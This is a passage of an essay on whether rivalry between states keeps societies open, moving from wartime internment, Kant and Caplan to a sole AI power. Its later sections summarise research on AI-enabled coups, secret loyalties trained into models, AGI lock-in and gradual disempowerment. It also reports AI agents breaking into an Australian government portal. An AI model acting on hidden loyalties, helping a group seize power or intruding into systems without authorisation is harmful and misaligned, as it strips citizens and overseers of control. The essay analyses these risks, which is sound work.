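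But the government did great harm to particular groups. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the west coast and put them in camps. Around two thirds were citizens, but many of those were children too young to vote, and their immigrant parents couldn't vote because the law barred them from becoming citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944. Although every domestic institution kept working, it was 1983 before an official commission found that military necessity had not justified the removals, and 1988 before Congress apologised and paid compensation.

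The Cold War purges did not last as long. In 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone taking a job in the executive branch. In 1951 he lowered the standard of proof to a reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty. According to Dudziak, officials then reopened the cases of 565 employees they had already cleared. There were Soviet spies in Washington, but the investigations also punished people for their opinions and friendships.

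The historian Hal Brands argues that McCarthyism had passed by the mid-1950s and that the rivalry was, on the whole, good for the United States because it made the country live up to its claims. Brenes and Jackson, in *Great-Power Competition Is Bad for Democracy*, see little evidence that such competition strengthens equal rights or the bonds between citizens. They disagree partly about how much of the progress on civil rights would have happened without the rivalry. Dudziak's records show that foreign opinion influenced officials, but there is no way to establish from records how long the campaigners would have needed without that influence.

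### Threatened borders

Statistical studies of threats mostly support the view that rivals close an open society. Gibler's *Outside-In* (2010) describes how a serious foreign threat concentrates power. Opposition politicians rally behind the leader because they don't want to look disloyal. The leader then uses this support to weaken institutions that could block him, such as an independent parliament, and may keep the extra power after the danger has passed. Gibler finds this effect most clearly with threats to territory, because people fear losing their homes and land. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, adds that states facing territorial threats need large land armies, which a leader can also use at home. It argues that an unsettled border can help turn a democracy into a dictatorship even if no war breaks out.

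Causation could partly run the other way in these patterns, because dictators may pick more fights over territory and democracies may settle their borders more readily. Threats can also affect repression in opposing ways. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023), which studied developing countries from 1980 to 2016, found that threats directly increased repression by giving leaders political cover, but also led states to build stronger administrations, which tended to reduce it. A government with competent police and courts may have less need to torture people. To separate the two effects, the researchers had to assume that no omitted factor drives both administrative strength and repression, which is hard to be sure of.

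A free press may limit the damage that rivals do to an open society. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, argues that foreign threats are more likely to make citizens value order over freedom in non-democracies, where leaders can more easily exaggerate the danger. This would help explain why the United States recovered from McCarthyism, and it suggests that threats do the most harm in societies that are already fairly closed.

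### Approval, distance and consent

Sometimes the same enemy had both effects. While Japanese Americans were in the camps, Japan was telling the Chinese that the United States despised them, and it could cite an American law that had barred most Chinese immigrants since 1882. China was an important ally, so in 1943 President Roosevelt asked Congress to repeal the law, partly to counter Japanese propaganda, and Congress did, though it admitted only 105 Chinese immigrants a year. The government treated Chinese immigrants better because it wanted China's approval, and Japanese Americans much worse because it feared sabotage. Competition for approval tends to help people whose treatment foreigners can see and care about, but a threat to survival tends to hurt anyone who resembles the enemy.

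Distance matters because it is harder to attack across an ocean than across land. Gunitsky thinks democracy spread in the modern world partly because two democratic superpowers were fairly safe from attack. He presumably means Britain and the United States, which were both protected by the sea. Yet distance does not explain everything. Hawaii was much closer to Japan than California was, and more than a third of its people were of Japanese descent, but the authorities there interned fewer than 2 per cent of them. The islands' economy could not have functioned without the rest. Even so, people in Hawaii had little freedom, because the islands were under martial law for most of the war.

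South Korea is evidence against the view that a dangerous neighbour rules out democracy. Its capital lies within range of North Korean artillery, and its military rulers had long used the threat to justify repression. In June 1987 they gave in to huge protests and agreed to direct presidential elections. Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the following year, and the United States, whose troops helped defend the country, had urged the government not to use the army against the protesters. The North still threatened South Korea's survival, but the country's rulers also needed the approval of a democratic ally.

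A state has to bargain for people's consent only if they can refuse it. The rowers at Samos could refuse to obey the oligarchs, and British conscripts could have mutinied, as some French soldiers did in 1917. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, argue that people who feel threatened are mostly willing to give the army what it asks for. If so, a frightened public may ask for nothing in return. A state that fights with a small professional force, or mainly with missiles, has even less reason to bargain.

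These comparisons suggest that a rival is most likely to keep a society open if it is far away, competes for the good opinion of other countries, and forces the government to rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. But they draw on only a handful of cases, and a different selection might change how the conditions rank. Most of the cases are also societies that already had some elections or courts. Sparta had an enemy to watch and depended on the labour of its helots, but it used terror to control them.

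### When the last rival disappears

A state that loses its last rival loses one incentive to behave well. In her conclusion, Dudziak suggests that white officials who supported civil rights for Cold War reasons may have lost some of their commitment once they had improved the country's image. A government with no rival could still care what foreigners think, but foreigners it disappointed would have no other great power to turn to.

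A state whose rival collapses also loses an excuse for repression. South Africa's white government had banned its opponents for decades under anticommunist laws. In February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell, President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress and the Communist Party. Sanctions and unrest had made the change urgent, and de Klerk said the collapse of communism in eastern Europe had made it much less risky. Gunitsky notes that the end of Soviet patronage also weakened many African dictators. Western governments no longer needed dictators as allies either. In November 1991 donors suspended new aid to Kenya, which they had long supported, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi allowed opposition parties. Voters removed his party from power in 2002.

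Which loss matters more depends on the rival. A country whose neighbour was about to invade may become freer when the danger ends. A secure country that was competing for the world's good opinion has more to lose when the rivalry ends, because its rival was doing it some good and relatively little harm.

The two losses also differ in that a government can easily find a new enemy but cannot create a real competitor for other countries' loyalty. *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding* (2023) examines, as one possible source of democratic decline, how the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed politics inside the powers that had promoted democracy. The 2001 attackers belonged to a small organisation with no state of its own, yet American officials responded with secret prisons and mass surveillance. A government can also find an enemy at home. The senators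 who killed Tiberius Gracchus, thirteen years after Carthage fell, said he wanted to make himself king.

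## Would a sole world power stay open?

A sole world power would have no enemy able to resist it, and its critics would have nowhere to go. Even after Carthage fell, Rome still had foreign enemies, and Romans who lost a quarrel could still flee abroad. People who ask whether a sole power would stay open disagree about how much the freedom of ordinary states depends on having neighbours.

### Kant's warning

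Kant made the best-known case against a world state in 1795, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*. He thought independent neighbours were in a state of war unless a federation stopped them from fighting, but he preferred even this to one power absorbing the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The American philosopher John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. Rawls said he was following Kant and added little argument of his own, so his agreement is not much extra evidence.

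Kant's claim about territory is much less plausible today. He wrote when a letter could take weeks to cross Europe. India now has more people than the whole world had then, and about two thirds of its registered voters took part in the 2024 election.

Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), finds better reasons in Kant's other writings. Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, because his constitution gave nobody the authority to resist the sovereign. Fang argues that people would lose interest in criticising a world state, because its decisions would be very general and made far away, and few people could see how they were affected. A review that Fang cites found that people in larger municipalities participate less in politics. That finding may not extend to a world state, and Indian turnout suggests that size alone doesn't stop people from voting,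 though voting takes less effort than following what a government does.

A world state would also lack rivals, which Kant argued in 1784 give ambitious rulers a reason to loosen restrictions. He later wrote that in his day only the danger of war moderated despotism. If he was right, a ruler without enemies would have much less reason to leave people alone.

Some scholars read Kant's warning more narrowly. Fang reports that Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by force, and that Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and judged them by how they governed afterwards. If Kleingeld is right, the warning does not apply to a federation that countries join freely.

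Kant's "despotism" also differs from closure. He meant a government that carries out laws it has made itself, so even an elected assembly could be despotic. The same essay also supports the other side, because Kant claimed that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, if they were intelligent, by arranging their selfish aims so that each checked the others. Once such a constitution exists, these checks do not depend on a foreign neighbour, though Fang would answer that they depend on a public that cares whether they still work.

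### How dictatorships have ended

Kant worried mainly about how a world state would lose its freedom. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian world state would ever end. He points out in extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. Caplan wonders whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

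He thinks succession is their weak point. A regime that wants to keep up with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about those countries, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, travelled in western Europe in the 1970s and later wrote that the trips had shaken his belief in the superiority of socialist democracy.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes Caplan's argument that the leaders of a totalitarian world state would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation could make the regime safer, because the leaders could follow the simple rule of forbidding all change. A government with rivals has to work out which changes will strengthen it and which will bring it down, and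 it may guess wrong, as Gorbachev did.

North Korea is a problem for the first half of this argument. It has a rich, free neighbour whose people speak the same language, and its ruler, Kim Jong Un, went to school in Switzerland, yet the regime has survived two successions. Rivals give a closed state a chance to reopen, but it may still stay closed for generations.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. In a post for Econlib (2008), he admitted that this involved guesswork, and that he had never lost sleep over the possibility that exaggerated fears of global disaster would lead countries to unite under such a government. The estimate combines the chance that such a state appears with the chance that it lasts, so we can't use it to estimate how long an open world government would stay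 open.

A world government could do harm without becoming totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, by the legal scholar Ilya Somin, lists three dangers. The most likely and least serious is that a world government would stifle diversity and competition. The second is that people could no longer escape a bad government by emigrating. The third, global despotism, is the worst and least likely. The first two could happen under a government that holds honest elections.

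### Restraints on the inside

Most modern supporters of world government do not want to abolish existing states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, they usually favour gradual reforms towards a world federation or a democracy that crosses borders. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that this need not bring tyranny.

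The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further, calling a world state "inevitable", as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes. In a 2003 article he argued that people and nations fight to make others recognise them as equals, and that this becomes too dangerous as weapons improve. He therefore expected states to end up giving a common authority control over organised violence, perhaps within two centuries. He thought a world empire would be unstable because the peoples it had conquered would go on struggling for recognition, and that only an order that recognised everyone could last.

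Wendt's world state could leave most decisions to its members, who could even keep their own armies if they accepted joint decisions about using them. It would have no outside state to compare itself with, but Wendt argued that it could compare itself with its own violent past. That might work if historians were free to write about the past. His claim about instability is harder to rely on, since the Spartans denied the Messenians any recognition for some three centuries, and it took a Theban army to free them.

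In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney treats both anarchy between states and unchecked power within them as threats to people's security. He prefers an order in which the members of a union restrain one another, and his main historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up their right to make war on one another but kept their own militias, and the federal army was tiny, so the federal government could not easily have imposed a dictatorship.

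Internal restraints in that union kept anyone from seizing the whole country, but the southern states used their autonomy to protect slavery, and the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people. Deudney's proposal also only partly answers whether a sole world power would stay open. If members of a world union are strong enough to refuse its orders, they are close to being rivals, and the union is not fully a sole power.

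A reader commenting on Caplan's extracts at Econlib objected that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Another reader, Herb Kahler, replied that a world government might be easier to restrain in one respect, because a would-be despot needs a foreign enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers and a world federation would not have one. Hume noticed something similar in China, whose emperors neglected the army because they had no strong neighbours.

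The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) he says it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of self-enforcing global rules. It could also choose to leave most things alone. A world order can therefore be a singleton whether or not people can remove their rulers.

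A democratic singleton would have to let voters replace its officials while preventing anyone from overthrowing its elections. But the officials would control whatever means it used to suppress threats, and they would be tempted to classify the opposition as a threat. Bostrom accepted that if a singleton went wrong, the whole civilisation would go wrong with it.

### Futures that almost nobody would choose

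The best argument for a sole power is that rivalry can force harmful choices on everyone. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and won fights over territory. Other people had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admitted that nobody left memoirs about how they felt about the change, but he thinks the account is plausible.

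Unlike a ruler who refuses to listen, rival governments might all see an error and still not correct it, because each would lose too much by acting alone. British defenders of the slave trade made this kind of argument when they warned that France would take over the business. A sole power could not use this excuse, because it could ban a harmful weapon or trade without worrying that someone else would gain.

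Assadi thinks there are three ways to escape such pressure: a world government, strong cooperation among independent states, or defences so good that a state can safely ignore its competitors. If at least one of these is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both)

He gives no numbers. If each probability were 70 per cent, an invented figure, the result would be 34 per cent.

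Strong cooperation would keep the rival states and remove some of the pressure. Assadi describes how fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s without anyone in charge. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved one spot along each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Governments similarly agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, but fishermen can watch one another from their boats. Governments that agreed to give up a secret weapon would find it much harder to check that the others had done so.

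Assadi himself warns that moving towards a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson is more worried about this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he criticises the philosopher William MacAskill for wanting institutions that limit competition so that people have time to work out what is right. Hanson argues that any authority strong enough to do this could freeze the values of its own day. MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem in what he calls the lock-in paradox, which is that we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. A world government could let people choose their future, but only the first people to control it might get to choose.

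### A model with invented numbers

A small model can show which of these disagreements matter most. All its numbers are invented. Suppose an open state has a 1 per cent chance of closing in each electoral term. Call this c. The chance that it closes at least once in n terms is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

A 1 per cent risk at each election becomes a 63 per cent risk (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 four-year terms, or four centuries.

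A closed state may open again. Let r be the chance that it does so in any term, and p the share of time it is open in the long run. Over a long period it must reopen about as often as it closes, so c × p = r × (1 − p), which gives

p = r / (r + c)

Suppose domestic forces alone reopen a closed state 2 per cent of the time, and rivals raise this to 5 per cent.

| Chance of reopening per term | Average length of a closed period | Chance of being open after 100 terms | Share of time open in the long run |
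|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 37% | 0% |
| 2% | 50 terms | 68% | 67% |
| 5% | 20 terms | 83% | 83% |

If nothing can reopen the state, even a tiny risk of closure means that it will eventually close for good. This makes Caplan's argument important, because he gives reasons to think that r would be very low in a totalitarian world state. Wendt, by contrast, thinks that people's demand for recognition would keep r above zero.

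Rivals may also make a state more likely to close, since fear of an enemy helps leaders take more power. If rivals raised the chance of closing (c) from 1 to 2.5 per cent and the chance of reopening (r) from 2 to 5 per cent, the state would be open 67 per cent of the time, the same as without them. The long-run share of time open depends only on the ratio of r to c, so rivals increase it only if they raise the chance of reopening by a larger factor than the chance of closing.

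Rivals can also destroy one another. If the chance of a ruinous war is 0.2 per cent per term, the chance of at least one in 100 terms is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18 per cent. Suppose that nobody recovers from such a war, that war is equally likely whether states are open or closed, and that c, the chance per term that an open state closes, is 1 per cent with or without rivals. After 50 terms, a state with rivals has a 76 per cent chance of being open and not ruined, while a sole power with a 2 per cent chance per term of reopening once closed has a 74 per cent chance of being open. After 100 terms, both chances are 68 per cent. After 200, the sole power's chance is 67 per cent and the state with rivals' is 56 per cent, because the cumulative risk of war keeps growing.

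This result assumes that people in a closed sole power could reopen it as easily as people in a closed country with neighbours could by their own efforts. They might find it much harder, because they would have no exiles abroad and no foreign example. If they succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, the sole power's chance of being open after 200 terms would fall to 37 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a state with rivals.

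Averages also don't show how many people suffer at the same time. If ten states are each closed a third of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are closed at once is about 1 in 59,000. When a sole power closes, no open state is left to help. Real states are less independent than this, because they tend to open and close in waves, but several states would still be safer in this respect than one.

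The picture changes if the risk of closure falls over time. The chance that a state never closes is then

(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)…

which for small risks is close to e raised to the power −(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …). Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and each term is 2 per cent lower than in the term before, so that it halves about every 34 terms. All the future risks then add up to only 0.5. The chance of closing is 35 per cent over 100 terms and only 39 per cent over all time. A sole power like this would probably stay open forever even if nothing could reopen it. About half of the total risk would come in the first 34 terms, so the early years would matter most.

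There is some reason to expect the risk to fall. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 collapsed between 1950 and 1990. But Hungary was well above that level when V-Dem stopped counting it as a democracy in 2018. The risk could also rise if a sole power became complacent or its rulers slowly learned to escape its restraints. The model treats all these rates as given, but nobody has observed any of them for a sole power. New technology, including AI, could change them all.

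### America after 1991

The closest thing to a test is the period after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no rival of equal power. In the early 2000s it accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the world's military spending. Its elections, courts and press kept working, and the presidency passed peacefully from one party to the other in 1993, 2001 and 2009.

This is weak evidence that a sole power would stay open. The United States went through six presidential terms between 1993 and 2017. If the risk of closure was 1 per cent per term, it had a 94 per cent chance of staying open throughout. Even at 10 per cent per term, the chance was 53 per cent. V-Dem's scores for American democracy fell mainly after 2016, when China was already a serious rival, so a lack of competitors does not by itself explain the decline.

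The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is more informative about how such a power corrects its errors. The American government claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors had found no stockpiles, and France and Germany openly opposed the war, but neither could stop it. In autumn 2004 the government's own investigators reported that the stockpiles did not exist. Voters re-elected President George W. Bush a few weeks later, took Congress away from his party in 2006, and in 2008 chose Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start. Domestic institutions did establish the facts and remove the people responsible, but only after years of war, and the Iraqis, who suffered most, had no vote in those elections.

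Other countries also stayed independent throughout this period, so Americans could still compare their government with others, emigrate and seek refuge abroad. The comparisons may have become less useful in some ways, because independent governments provide fewer alternatives if they all follow the same advice. Assadi notes that national policies have arguably converged since the Cold War through international bodies, activist networks and shared debates among policymakers, and gives the example of similar rules on human cloning.

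Refuge abroad still mattered in the case of Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. In 2013 he gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. He met them in Hong Kong and ended up in Moscow, where American prosecutors could not reach him. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was unlawful, and Congress voted to end it. A leaker does not always need a foreign refuge. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, stayed in the United States and stood trial. The judge dismissed the charges because of serious government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Under a sole world power, everyone who exposed a secret would have to risk prosecution as Ellsberg did.

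## Could one open AI power correct itself without rivals?

Advanced AI is probably the most likely way for one country or alliance to end up without rivals. In late 2026 the United States is the leading candidate, but it is not close to that position. Chinese developers are less than a year behind, and China has nuclear weapons that no American AI can disarm.

### A lead of about seven months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index. In its data, which run to December 2025, the top model has been American since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

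The gap between American and Chinese AI models may be growing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported estimates that put it at up to nine months, after Washington made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad. On the index it cites, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The gap looks much smaller on other tests. In *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* (Mint), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence compare scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a different benchmark. Both measures could be right, because a test can't separate good models very well when they all score in the eighties.

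Chinese developers stay this close partly by learning from American ones. American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese labs close half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. It also suggests that the true gap is about two months longer than the published one, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

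The two governments still have to negotiate. In September they agreed to hold formal talks on AI by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The following day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

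### How a short lead could become a permanent one

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast AI increases what a country can do. If capability doubles every d months, a country seven months ahead has 2^(7/d) times its rival's capability. With one doubling a year, that is about 1.5 times, which is useful but far from dominance. With a doubling every three months it is 5 times, and with one every month it is 128 times. Forethought expects growth to speed up in roughly this way once AI does the research that improves AI. If nobody stopped the rival, it would reach the same point seven months later, so the leader's advantage would be very large but brief, and much would depend on what the leader did in those months.

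Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, explains how the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whom its systems will obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to far more capable systems, the board could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building similar systems. The board would also decide whether to give this power back.

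Several things could prevent a sole AI power from emerging. Factories and weapons take time to build, however clever their designer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat. Spies could steal the technology. Forethought says other countries could also threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, until the leader shared its models. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so even a small country has some leverage for now. Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and a sole AI power may never appear.

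### Soldiers who can refuse

Popper expected tyrants to depend on other people only until one man could overpower everybody else. AI could make that possible.

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Enough members got into the building to vote down the decree, 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it partly credited the decree's defeat to ordinary citizens and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that obeyed only the president would probably have kept the members out and prevented the vote.

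*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, perhaps openly, on the grounds that they are cheaper and faster. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, and the model could pass that loyalty on to its successors if it helped to build them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup that nobody else had the means to resist. Any of these would be a disaster for an ordinary country, but in a sole power it would be a disaster for everyone, because no foreign government could give refuge to the losers.

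The American and Chinese promise to involve humans in military decisions helps only a little. As Bessent described it, the promise concerns major military operations, and involving a single commander is enough to keep it. In South Korea, it mattered that thousands of people had to cooperate and many were reluctant.

Citizens could also lose their leverage over their rulers without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines do nearly all the work, a government can fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, and it has less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content. People would still have the vote, but rulers who ignored an election would have much less to fear from a general strike.

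States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest precedent. Many of them are dictatorships, although political scientists dispute how much oil is to blame. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one, so strong institutions may survive a government's financial independence from its citizens if they existed beforehand. But the comparison covers only part of the problem, because oil has never replaced Norway's police and army, as AI might.

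Kulveit and his co-authors also think that competition makes this worse, since a state that keeps slow and expensive humans in charge may fall behind one that does not. A sole power would not face that pressure and could keep human judges, officers and tax inspectors for as long as it liked, which is a real advantage.

### One election every forty years

AI could also make elections too slow to correct political errors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A four-year term would then contain forty years of change, as if Americans had voted in 1984 and next in 2024. They compare this to everyone living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would barely have time to use Popper's method of changing one thing, watching the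 results and then adjusting.

Forethought points out that leaders who can secure their position for ten years can use those years to secure it for twenty more, and then for forty, so they would not need a permanent plan to stay in power. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. These figures are invented, but they show that a falling risk protects a closed state as much as an open one.

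Leaders' deaths have always limited how long a totalitarian regime can go uncorrected. Caplan saw succession as the weak point of such regimes, and AI might remove that weakness by extending leaders' lives or copying their minds. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo and the police with copies of himself. A regime like that would never have to risk a successor who might reform it, as Gorbachev did.

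### A constitution with its own army

AI could also protect an open society against its own rulers. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if nobody outside could overpower it. Forethought explains how a sole power could use such an institution to enforce a constitution.

The government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then make every police and military AI obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building AI systems that did not. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroyed one. The systems in daily use would change as they learned, so the government would periodically reload the original and have it check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander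 Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had to interpret the American constitution.

If that constitution guaranteed free elections, it would do much to solve Popper's problem of the majority that votes for a tyrant. If a president cancelled an election, the army and the police would not carry out the president's orders. This safeguard could fail, but it would be much better than any Popper knew.

But the founders' mistakes would have the same protection. Madison and Hamilton's constitution of 1787 required the free states to return people who had escaped from slavery and prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. A faithful AGI would have enforced both rules. It would also have allowed amendments, but three quarters of the states must agree to them. In 1860 there were 15 slave states, enough to block an amendment even in today's union of fifty states. Americans abolished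 slavery by amendment only after a civil war, and an AGI that kept the peace would have prevented the war.

A cautious government might therefore entrench only the procedure for removing rulers and leave every policy open. This would be much safer, but any such procedure must specify who may vote, and past societies have made some of their worst mistakes on that question. The founders of an AI power would have to decide whether digital minds count as people. If they wrongly excluded digital minds, those minds would have no vote to correct the mistake.

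### AI as a critic

AI would help most with the first two steps of correction, noticing an error and making it known. In the harvest story, an AI system could estimate the crop from satellite images without asking the governor. It could also read every farmer's complaint and find patterns that no one could see from a single village. A clerk's letter would no longer have to go through the governor, unless the governor controlled the system that sorted the letters.

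Some evidence suggests that AI can also improve public discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read a small group's opinions on a political question and write a statement that all the members could accept. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups that used it became less divided. This is encouraging, but a group can agree on something false, or something cruel to people outside the group.

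The same technology can mislead people. In experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. A government that controlled the country's main AI system would be able to persuade people more effectively than any newspaper could. Even under an honest government, if everybody asked the same system for advice, they would all share its mistakes.

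AI is less likely to reveal a mistaken value that the whole society shares. A model trained on a society's own books and rewarded for answers its users like will tend to pick up that society's values, much as a person who grew up there would. People could train models on other traditions, or on texts from other centuries, and argue with them. This might produce something like Popper's culture clash without contact with foreigners. But somebody would still have to choose the traditions, and users could switch off a model that offended them.

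### Neighbours who cannot reach one another

Several independent AI powers would not necessarily correct one another's errors either. Forethought describes a world of "defense-dominance", in which holding territory is so much easier than taking it that even weak states are safe from strong ones. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways past them. The advantage could last much longer once few new weapons were left to invent, especially between settlements around different stars.

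Strong defences would let a small state shelter exiles without fear of their government. They would also protect reformers. The Poles could have kept their constitution of 1791 if Russia had been unable to invade. But the threat of defeat would disappear, so no army could free a subject people as the Thebans freed the Messenians. Rulers could keep a closed state closed for as long as they liked, even if its free neighbours could see what was happening there.

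AI powers might also agree to freeze the world as it is. Two countries could sign a treaty and build it into all their military and police AIs, as with a constitution, so that neither could break it. This would appeal to both because it could end the danger of war between them. But each would have to verify that the other's systems obeyed the treaty, which would take a far better understanding of how AI models work than anyone has today.

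The states could also use such a treaty against their own subjects. In 1819 the Austrian minister Klemens von Metternich persuaded the German states to censor their presses and watch their universities under common rules, known as the Carlsbad Decrees. A professor dismissed by one state could not teach in any of the others, so Germany's dozens of separate governments no longer offered the refuge that Wolff had found in Marburg a century earlier. The decrees lapsed in 1848, when revolutions frightened the governments that enforced them. A similar agreement enforced by AI systems might last longer, because revolutions would not frighten those systems and might not happen at all.

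Independent states can still be useful to one another in less dramatic ways. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal, and Australia responded with an inquiry into the company. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions the incident along with similar intrusions into American government sites. Australia is a very friendly rival, since it is a close ally of the United States and has no leading AI developer of its own. But its officials answer to Australian voters, and an American decision to overlook the matter would not have bound them.

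Australia can question OpenAI and restrict its business in Australia, but it cannot shut down a data centre in Texas. Its influence also depends on OpenAI wanting Australian customers and on Washington tolerating the inquiry. With only one AI power, any official who investigated an AI developer would work for the same government that relied on the developer's systems. Accountability would still be possible, since courts and parliaments investigate their own governments fairly often, but if they failed, there would be no one else to turn to.

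### One project, several or a joint one

People who want democracies to win the AI race argue that if one power is going to be able to dictate to everyone else, it should be one whose citizens can remove its government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would also give the United States and its allies time to make their systems safe. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage and then share the benefits with countries that agreed to support it. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

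The argument gives a good reason to want an open power to win, since a dictatorship with the same lead would be much worse. But it gives less reason to think that the winner would stay open once AI had replaced its soldiers and its rivals could no longer object. The United States stayed open after 1991, but it still needed human soldiers, and other countries were still independent.

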